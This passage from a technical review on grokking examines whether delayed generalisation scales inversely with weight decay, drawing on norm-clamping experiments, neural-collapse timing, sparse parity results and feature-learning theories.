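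Their theorem contains the inverse relation for gradient descent with squared loss, smooth activations and restrictions on the network's shape and starting weights. After on the order of ln(1/ε₁)/η steps, the training loss is below ε₁. After on the order of ln(1/ε₂)/(ηλ) steps, the spread within each class is at most of order ε₁ + ε₂. Only the second step count includes λ. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the time to collapse, which could happen much sooner. Proving that the wait is inversely proportional to λ would also require a matching lower bound.

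#### How long collapse takes

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) measured the time to collapse at four weight decays, where collapse means that the variance within classes has fallen below 1% of the variance between them. The network had five hidden layers and was trained on all 60,000 MNIST images with Adam and coupled decay. Training used cross-entropy loss for the first 200 epochs and squared loss after that, because the features did not collapse under cross-entropy alone.

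| λ | Epochs to collapse | Epochs after the change of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 380 | 180 |
| 0.00005 | 290 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 297 | 97 |
| 0.0005 | No collapse in three runs | |

Between the weakest and strongest weight decay that led to collapse, the total time scaled as λ^−0.11 and the time after the change of loss as λ^−0.27. If the time after the change had been inversely proportional to λ, it would have been about 970 epochs at λ = 0.00001, instead of 180.

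Coupled decay may be part of the reason, since Adam largely cancels λ when the gradient of the loss is small. The learning rate also fell during training, and weight decay had already acted for 200 epochs before the loss function changed, so subtracting those epochs doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay.

Rupa times the collapse of the training features, not test accuracy, so these numbers aren't evidence against the inverse relation for grokking. In the baseline run at λ = 0.0001, training accuracy was 100% from epoch 10, and test accuracy was probably high by then too, given standard starting weights and all of MNIST. The study does show that a stable threshold isn't enough to produce a 1/λ rule. The average size of the features at collapse was nearly the same at all three values of λ, about 1.03 with a variation of 6%. For the time to collapse to be proportional to 1/λ, the features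 must also approach that size at a speed proportional to λ, and here they didn't.

### Sparse parity

Sparse parity is an artificial task, like modular addition, but its solution doesn't involve sines and cosines. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends only on whether the number of ones in a few particular positions, such as the second, fifth and ninth, is odd or even. The network isn't given these positions, so it has to learn which bits matter and ignore the rest.

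The same research group has reported opposite outcomes on parity. In the delay-law paper of March 2026, Truong and colleagues found no delay in any of 15 runs, and the squared norm V was higher at the end of training than at memorisation. They count this as a correct prediction because, under their theory, a delay requires the norm to fall. But the theory takes both norms from the finished run, so the result is a consistency check, and the theory could not have been used before training to predict that parity would not grok.

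In June, Truong and colleagues did find grokking on sparse parity, using a plain feedforward network without normalisation or an embedding layer. A fourfold change in the learning rate η changed the grokking time about fourfold, an exponent of about 1, while the norm at grokking changed by only 3%. Stronger weight decay λ lowered that norm and brought grokking forward. They didn't fit grokking time against λ, so the exponent for λ is still unknown here.

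The difference between the two papers must come from the set-up, not the task. The amount of training data is a likely cause. With enough examples, finding the relevant bits may be as quick as memorising, so that training and test accuracy rise together, as they nearly do on modular addition when the network trains on a larger share of the pairs. The June paper doesn't give the number of bits or the values of λ for this task, which makes a closer comparison difficult. It reports that on parity the norm at grokking changed with the amount of data, whereas on modular addition it stayed within 1–2%.

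### Which tasks have a real test of the exponent?

Testing the relation requires measuring grokking time at several weight decays and reporting enough data to estimate a slope. Only experiments on modular arithmetic, Liu and colleagues' copying task and, over a narrow range, MNIST come close. The recent paper *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* derives, for any dataset, how weight decay leaves a small training error after the network has fitted its data. It argues that this error drives the later learning, but its experiments use only modular addition.

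| Task | Source | Weight decays | Event timed | Test of the exponent for grokking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* | 90 | Test accuracy passes 10% | Yes, roughly 1/(ηλ) |
| Copying task | Liu and colleagues | Sweep from 0.03 to 1 | 95% test accuracy | Yes, about 1 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | Liu and colleagues | Sweep from 0.001 to 10 | 70% test accuracy | Partly, about 1 from 0.1 to 1 |
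| MNIST | Sakamoto and Sato | Several | Rise in test accuracy | No, curves only |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | Golechha | One | Rise in test accuracy | No |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | Rupa | Four | Neural collapse | No |
| MNIST, 512 images, and CIFAR-10 | Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari | Up to 15 above zero | Best test accuracy | No, but about 1 for this event |
| IMDb | Liu and colleagues | One with a delay | Rise in test accuracy | No |
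| QM9 | Liu and colleagues | Zero only | Drop in test loss | No |
| Sparse parity | Truong and colleagues | Several | Rise in test accuracy | No, only for the learning rate |

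## Is the shrinking weight norm the cause of the delay?

The simple derivation of the inverse relation assumes that weight decay shrinks the weights until their norm reaches a fixed threshold, w_c, where the network generalises. Experiments that control the norm directly show that its size can greatly change the delay before generalisation, but also that a network can grok at many different norms, so the norm does not have to reach w_c.

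The 1/λ rule could hold without a threshold norm. For weak decay, Boursier and colleagues derive it from weights that move along the set of solutions at a speed proportional to λ. The existence of a threshold affects whether the logarithm in ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) has any meaning, and whether the rule should also hold in networks where the total norm matters little.

### Freezing the norm at memorisation

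In their May 2026 first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 97 and intervened as soon as training accuracy reached 99%. They ran each version with three seeds for up to 30,000 steps.

| Intervention | Runs that grokked | Weight norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | Fell |
| Multiply all weights by 0.9 once | 3 of 3 | Fell |
| Hold the norm at its current value | 0 of 3 | Constant |
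| Switch off weight decay | 0 of 3 | Rose |

The runs without an intervention grokked after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. Test accuracy was still at chance at the end of the six failed runs.

The two interventions that stopped grokking are more similar than they appear. To hold the norm constant, the training code multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every step. Decoupled decay also multiplies all the weights by a common factor, 1 − ηλ, so the rescaling cancels it. This leaves training without weight decay, at a learning rate about 0.1% higher. Weight decay therefore had practically no effect in these runs, although Truong and colleagues describe it as still on.

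Six failures in 30,000 steps don't show that these networks would never grok. The frozen norm was about 109, while the untouched networks grokked at a norm of about 48. The same group found a month later that a much smaller excess can prevent grokking within a similar number of steps. Where decay was off and the norm rose, rounding errors in the softmax may also have stopped learning permanently, as Prieto and colleagues describe.

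The direction of the weights hardly changed in the failed runs either. Truong and colleagues measured the angle between the current weights and those at memorisation. In the networks that grokked, this angle was about 47° at the time of grokking. At the end of training, it was only 13° with the norm frozen and 10° without weight decay.

### Holding the norm at other values

In June 2026, Truong and colleagues held the norm at a range of values instead of a single value. They used an MLP with learned embeddings for the two numbers, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 59 with AdamW and λ = 1. Without clamping, this network grokked at a norm of 54.6. In the clamped runs, after memorisation, they rescaled the weights at the end of every step to keep the norm at ρ times that value. Each clamped run had the same starting weights and data as an unclamped run.

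These are the median grokking times over 16 seeds, with grokking defined as 90% test accuracy:

| ρ | Norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at every norm in the table. At η = 0.001, raising the norm by about half, from 46.4 to 71.0, made the wait 19 times as long. A few runs at ρ = 1.30 hadn't finished by step 30,000, so the true factor may be slightly larger.

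Up to about ρ = 1.25, the times follow

T_grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

so each extra 10% of norm roughly doubles the wait. A finer sweep with ten norms gave an exponent of 7.64 (95% confidence interval 7.47 to 7.81). For p = 41, 53, 59 and 71, the separate values were 7.92, 7.56, 7.42 and 7.07. They fall steadily as p rises, but Truong and colleagues consider the drift small enough to be noise and fit one value, 7.49, to all four.

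Growth is slower than exponential at the top of the range. With p = 41 and ρ = 1.30, the exponential predicts about 100,000 steps, but the network took 39,000. These runs had a budget of 160,000 steps, and all of them grokked. Small tasks also have a lower limit on ρ. At p = 31 and ρ = 0.85, the network memorised its data but didn't grok within the budget, perhaps because such small weights can't easily represent the solution.

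The rescaling itself doesn't seem to cause the delay. At ρ = 1, the network was rescaled in the same way after every step and grokked about as fast as the network without rescaling.

#### What the clamp says about weight decay

As in the freezing experiment, the clamp cancels decoupled decay, because it shrinks the weights by whatever amount keeps their norm constant. These networks therefore grokked even though λ had almost no influence on them.

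This follows from how decoupled decay works. In a single step, it changes only the overall scale of the weights, so it can affect what the network learns only through that change and the way later gradient steps respond to it. In this sense the norm is the link between weight decay and the delay, at least for AdamW with the same decay on all weight matrices.

But a classifier's norm does not have to fall below a threshold before it can generalise. Musat's two-weight model of addition shows what such a threshold would look like. When the model fits its training data perfectly, its test error is exactly V − 2, where V is the squared norm, so the error stays at 2 if the norm stays at its memorisation value of 2. By contrast, Lyu and colleagues pointed out that multiplying a classifier's weights by a constant can leave its answers unchanged. A classifier can therefore have a generalising solution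 at a norm of 71 as well as at 46, and the clamped networks found one at both.

### A single rescaling has little effect

If the wait were only the time needed for the norm to shrink to a threshold, a sudden cut in the norm should shorten it. Truong and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the weights by 0.9 at memorisation. Their first-passage formula predicts that grokking would then come about 420 steps earlier. The median result was 80 steps later, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. The prediction lies just outside this interval, but three seeds are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that.

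The larger experiment on the MLP is clearer. Truong and colleagues rescaled the norm once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its usual grokking value, and then released it. The median grokking time stayed within about 15% of the normal one. When they clamped the norm continuously, over the narrower range from 0.9 to 1.15, the median changed 7.3-fold. The single rescaling had little effect because the optimiser soon brings the norm back to where it would have been. Starting training from smaller weights had little effect for the same reason.

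By contrast, halving the starting weights removed the delay in Liu and colleagues' copying task, because the network then started near a norm suited to generalisation. In modular addition, the norm rises during memorisation even from a small start, so its initial value soon stops mattering.

A uniform rescaling also leaves the direction of the weight vector unchanged. If the vector still has to rotate by 47° after memorisation, making all the weights 10% smaller does not reduce that angle. Lowering the norm can shorten the delay substantially only if the norm is low during the rotation.

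### LayerNorm weakens the link

LayerNorm rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. If a layer's output goes straight into a LayerNorm, doubling that layer's weights barely changes the LayerNorm's output. The total norm then includes many weights whose overall scale has little effect on what the network computes.

Truong and colleagues compared one-layer attention models with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the amount of training data, while the norm of the unembedding (the last matrix, which turns the final signals into answers) varied by only 3–5%. No LayerNorm follows the unembedding, so its size still sets how large the outputs are. But holding its norm above the usual value delayed grokking by no more than about a factor of two, and doing the same to an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

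Without LayerNorm, the norm mattered even more than in the MLP:

| ρ | Norm | Median T_grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 31.4 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 36.9 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 42.4 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 44.3 | 99,920 |

The exponent was 15.45 instead of about 7.5, so each extra 10% of norm made the wait nearly five times as long. All 16 runs at each norm grokked.

These results are some evidence against the idea that the inverse relation comes from the total norm. The transformer in the first-passage paper has LayerNorm, according to the paper's appendix, and its grokking times still followed a rule close to 1/λ. Manir and Rupa's transformer also uses LayerNorm, but its sweep was too noisy to test the idea.

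The freezing experiment stopped the same first-passage transformer from grokking within 30,000 steps, which seems to conflict with the weak effect of clamping under LayerNorm. One difference is that the freeze held all the weights at 2.3 times their usual grokking norm, whereas the June experiments with LayerNorm held one group at a time. The appendix may also be wrong that the one-layer model has LayerNorm. It gives the two-layer model the same kind of block, but elsewhere the paper says its main two-layer model has no LayerNorm. Repeating the freeze on matched networks with and without LayerNorm would settle whether the results conflict.

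### The norm at grokking depends on λ

For a given task and weight decay, networks grok at similar weight norms. In the MLP of Truong and colleagues, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30% to 65%. The choice of accuracy threshold also made little difference, with a norm of 55.0 at 80% test accuracy and 54.2 at 95%. The norm at grokking increased with the size of the task, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

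But w_c also depends on λ. It rises from 49 at λ = 3 to 63 at λ = 0.3, roughly as λ^(−0.11). Each tenfold cut in λ therefore lowers ln(w₀/w_c) by about 0.25 if the starting norm w₀ stays the same.

How much this matters depends on how far the norm has to fall:

| w₀/w_c before the cut | ln(w₀/w_c) before | After a tenfold cut in λ | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

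The first row is like the MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues, and the second is closer to modular addition. Weaker decay also raises the norm at memorisation, which offsets part of the effect. But the formula can't hold indefinitely with a fixed starting norm, because after about three tenfold cuts the logarithm in the second row would reach zero, and so would the predicted wait.

Manir and Rupa saw a larger shift in single runs of their transformer. The root-mean-square weight at grokking was 0.0254 at λ = 1 and 0.0160 at λ = 5. They still describe the norm at grokking as a consistent threshold, because it varied by only 14.5% across five networks of the same width. That average hides how the norm depends on λ within one architecture.

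#### The same relation from the clamp

The clamp suggests that λ could affect the delay without a threshold, because weaker decay leaves the network at a higher norm, where it learns the general solution more slowly. The norm rises from 49 to 63 when λ falls from 3 to 0.3. On the MLP's exponential curve, that rise makes the delay about 6.8 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.84 on 1/λ.

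The step from λ = 1 to 0.3 fits even better. Holding the norm at 62.8, almost exactly where networks grok at λ = 0.3, made the delay 3.3 times as long, which is the factor the inverse relation predicts.

This calculation assumes that a freely trained network takes as long to grok as a network clamped at the norm where the free one groks. Truong and colleagues found this roughly true for λ between 1 and 8, but they don't give free grokking times for λ = 0.3. A free network also spends part of the time before grokking at higher norms. The agreement is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, and the exponential curve doesn't explain why the exponent on 1/λ should be exactly 1.

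Truong and colleagues instead argue from the high norms that no value of weight decay can bring a network to the slow states with norms between 63 and 71, so the long delays there can't be an effect of weak regularisation. But their comparison covers only λ of 1 and above, and they measured a norm of 63 at λ = 0.3. Lower values of λ would probably reach the rest of the range.

The same doubt applies to their contrast with sparse parity, where clamping the norm high had the same effect as reducing weight decay. They take this as a difference between the two tasks, but the difference may only reflect which values of λ they tried.

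### The case against the norm

#### Networks that grok while the norm grows

According to Truong and colleagues, Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties other than the squared norm and found that the norm often grows while the network generalises. Notsawo's group also found that depth alone can lead to grokking without any explicit penalty. Golechha's MNIST run is another example of grokking with a rising norm. If these observations are right, a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking in general.

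Truong and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to networks where the norm sets the scale of the outputs. This narrower claim is reasonable, because the clamp still has a large effect in such networks. But it means the norm can't explain every case of delayed generalisation.

The evidence against the shrinking norm as the cause of the delay is weaker evidence against the inverse relation, because the theorem by Notsawo and colleagues includes the factor 1/(ηλ) for any suitable penalty. A network that groks because of a sparsity penalty could follow a 1/λ rule even while its weight norm rises.

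#### Different delays at the same norm

Minegishi and colleagues (2023) studied "grokking tickets", subnetworks that contain only some of the original network's connections. According to Truong and colleagues' summary, such a subnetwork generalises faster than a dense network with the same norm. If so, the norm alone can't determine the delay.

Manir and Rupa's results support the same conclusion. At λ = 0.0005, their MLP grokked after 180,000 steps with ReLU and after 54,000 with GELU. The root-mean-square weights at grokking were almost equal, at 0.0219 and 0.0236. (The 6.9-fold difference in grokking time that they report compares the ReLU network with a GELU network trained at twice the weight decay.) They conclude that the norm reaches the threshold sooner with GELU.

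Alternatively, both networks may have spent much of the wait near the same low norm, and the one with ReLU took longer to reach the general solution there. If the weight decay was coupled, it would have needed only about 15,000 steps by itself to bring the norm from its initial 0.209 down to 0.022. Manir and Rupa describe a fast initial fall towards a low plateau, which fits this explanation, though each configuration had only one seed.

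The clamp experiment is consistent with both results because it compares the same network at different norms, while Minegishi and colleagues change which connections exist, and Manir and Rupa change the activation function. Changing the connections or the activation function can alter C in T = C/λ without altering the exponent of λ.

#### The effective learning rate

Lyle and colleagues argued in 2025 that what matters is the size of each update relative to the weights, often called the effective learning rate. Truong and colleagues report that raising it sped up feature learning. This is a serious objection to the clamp. A step of fixed length turns a large weight vector less than a small one, so holding the norm high could delay grokking simply by making the weights change direction more slowly.

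For the MLP, the clamp experiment gives good evidence that the delay doesn't depend only on the learning rate relative to the weights, because it varied the learning rate as well as the norm. The network with ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.008 took 16,893 steps to grok, while the one with ρ = 0.85 and η = 0.001 took 1,492. Relative to the weights, the first network's learning rate was about five times as large, so it should have grokked sooner if that were all that mattered. At a given norm, raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3.

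This answer doesn't apply to networks with LayerNorm. The scale of most weights in these networks has very little effect on the outputs, so the norm influences training mainly by changing the effective learning rate.

It could also lead to the inverse relation. Suppose that AdamW's steps have no consistent direction and the norm has settled at its equilibrium, where V = ηN/(2λ) for N weights. Each step has a length of about η√N, so it turns the weights by about

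η√N / √V = √(2ηλ)

radians. Random turns add up with the square root of their number, so after n steps the total is about √(2ηλn), as long as the angle isn't too large. Turning by a fixed angle then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), and no norm threshold is involved.

This is only a scaling argument. For a turn of 47° at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, it gives about 340 steps, while the first-passage transformer needed about 2,800. Real updates aren't random, and the norm is still falling during most of the delay. However, Truong and colleagues found that the angle at grokking was fairly stable, averaging 53° with a standard deviation of 8° across 12 settings with different λ, learning rates, tasks and architectures.

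### Weight decay as the driver of feature learning

In another group of theories, the norm plays a minor role. According to these theories, weight decay keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly, and the network learns better features from the small remaining error.

#### Tian's account

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, studies a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss. The hidden layer starts with random features. In the first phase, memorisation, it barely changes, and the output layer learns to fit the training labels from these features.

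With weight decay, the output layer settles at the ridge regression solution, which leaves some error. If the features represent a certain part of the target with strength s, the fraction of that part left unfitted is

λ / (s + λ)

With s = 1, the error is 9% at λ = 0.1 and 1% at λ = 0.01. Backpropagating this error through the output layer produces a gradient that changes the hidden features. Without weight decay, a perfect fit would leave no error, so the hidden layer would receive no gradient.

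For a wide network with random features, Tian shows that the gradient reaching the hidden layer is proportional to

λ / [(A + λ)(B + λ)]

where A grows with the width of the network and B with the number of training examples. When λ is small compared with both, the gradient is proportional to λ. If features improve at a speed proportional to λ, the time they need is proportional to 1/λ. Tian notes that this agrees with both the grokking result of Liu and colleagues and the earlier one by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari.

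The formula also implies that the gradient is largest at λ = √(AB) and shrinks under stronger decay. Grokking time should therefore depend less on λ as λ approaches that value. In several sweeps on modular addition, grokking time levels off at strong decay, but these sweeps used AdamW and the cause may be different.

In Tian's experiment on addition mod 71, networks with 2,048 hidden neurons trained on 40% of the pairs grokked with weight decay λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. The results are averaged over 15 seeds. The output weights changed a lot first and the hidden weights changed later, as the theory predicts.

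Tian stresses that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary. The gradient also carries useful information early in training, before the output layer has fitted the labels. A high learning rate or a slower fit can give the hidden layer enough time to start learning during that period. This would explain why some networks grok at λ = 0.

The 1/λ scaling follows from the size of the gradient, but the theory doesn't derive how long the transition between the phases takes, so it doesn't prove that grokking time scales as 1/λ. Adam is a bigger problem for the argument because its steps don't shrink with the gradient. The argument therefore gives a 1/λ rule for plain gradient descent, but extending it to AdamW requires further assumptions.

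#### The spectral theory

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (September 2026) studies the next stage, in which the error changes the features and the changed features reduce the error. It describes features by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small change to the weights can move the outputs in a given direction. Let Λ be the kernel's strength in a direction that the task needs. In modular addition, such a direction is one of the sine and cosine waves in the general solution.

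Suppose the error adjusts quickly to the current features. In suitable units, and for a network with two layers of weights, Λ then changes as

dΛ/dt = 2λ·[ ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ]

where y is the size of the target in that direction and a measures how strongly the error improves the features. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the error, and the second is shrinkage by weight decay. Both have the factor 2λ in front, so for small λ the whole process runs on a clock of 1/λ. In training steps, the clock is 1/(ηλ).

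The network generalises when Λ passes some threshold. With ay = 1, a starting value of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, the equation gives these waiting times:

| λ | Wait | λ × wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 830 | 0.41 |
| 0.005 | 86 | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.61 |
| Above 0.106 | Never | |

When weight decay is weak, the delay is almost exactly inversely proportional to λ. For λ between 0.005 and 0.05, the exponent drops to about 0.84. When λ is above 0.106, the strength of useful features, Λ, levels off before it reaches the threshold. The theory thus also has a threshold, but it applies to Λ, which can grow while the weight norm falls.

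This picture assumes squared loss, coupled decay, full-batch gradient descent and a single important direction. It also assumes that the error strengthens useful features (a > 0), which the paper supports with observations but doesn't prove.

The 1/(ηλ) timing in the paper's large grids of runs can't confirm the mechanism behind the delay, as the paper notes. Linear models also have a 1/(ηλ) delay, even though their features never change. A norm threshold, a slow rotation of the weights and the gradual growth of features all lead to roughly the same exponent, so a more precise sweep over λ would not distinguish them.

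#### Watching the features

Measuring the features during the delay gives better evidence. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports that in an MLP trained on addition mod 97, periodic structure in the kernel kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and that training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) found similar changes with cross-entropy loss. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition mod 31 and examined a period chosen in advance, from step 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this period, the networks answered every training pair correctly, and the training loss varied by less than 8% in each run, but test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The share of hidden activity that depended only on the sum a + b grew from about 2% to 12%.

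Their optimiser takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so a nearly flat loss didn't stop the weights from moving. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at regular intervals, using only the training pairs. These new layers reached 90% test accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did.
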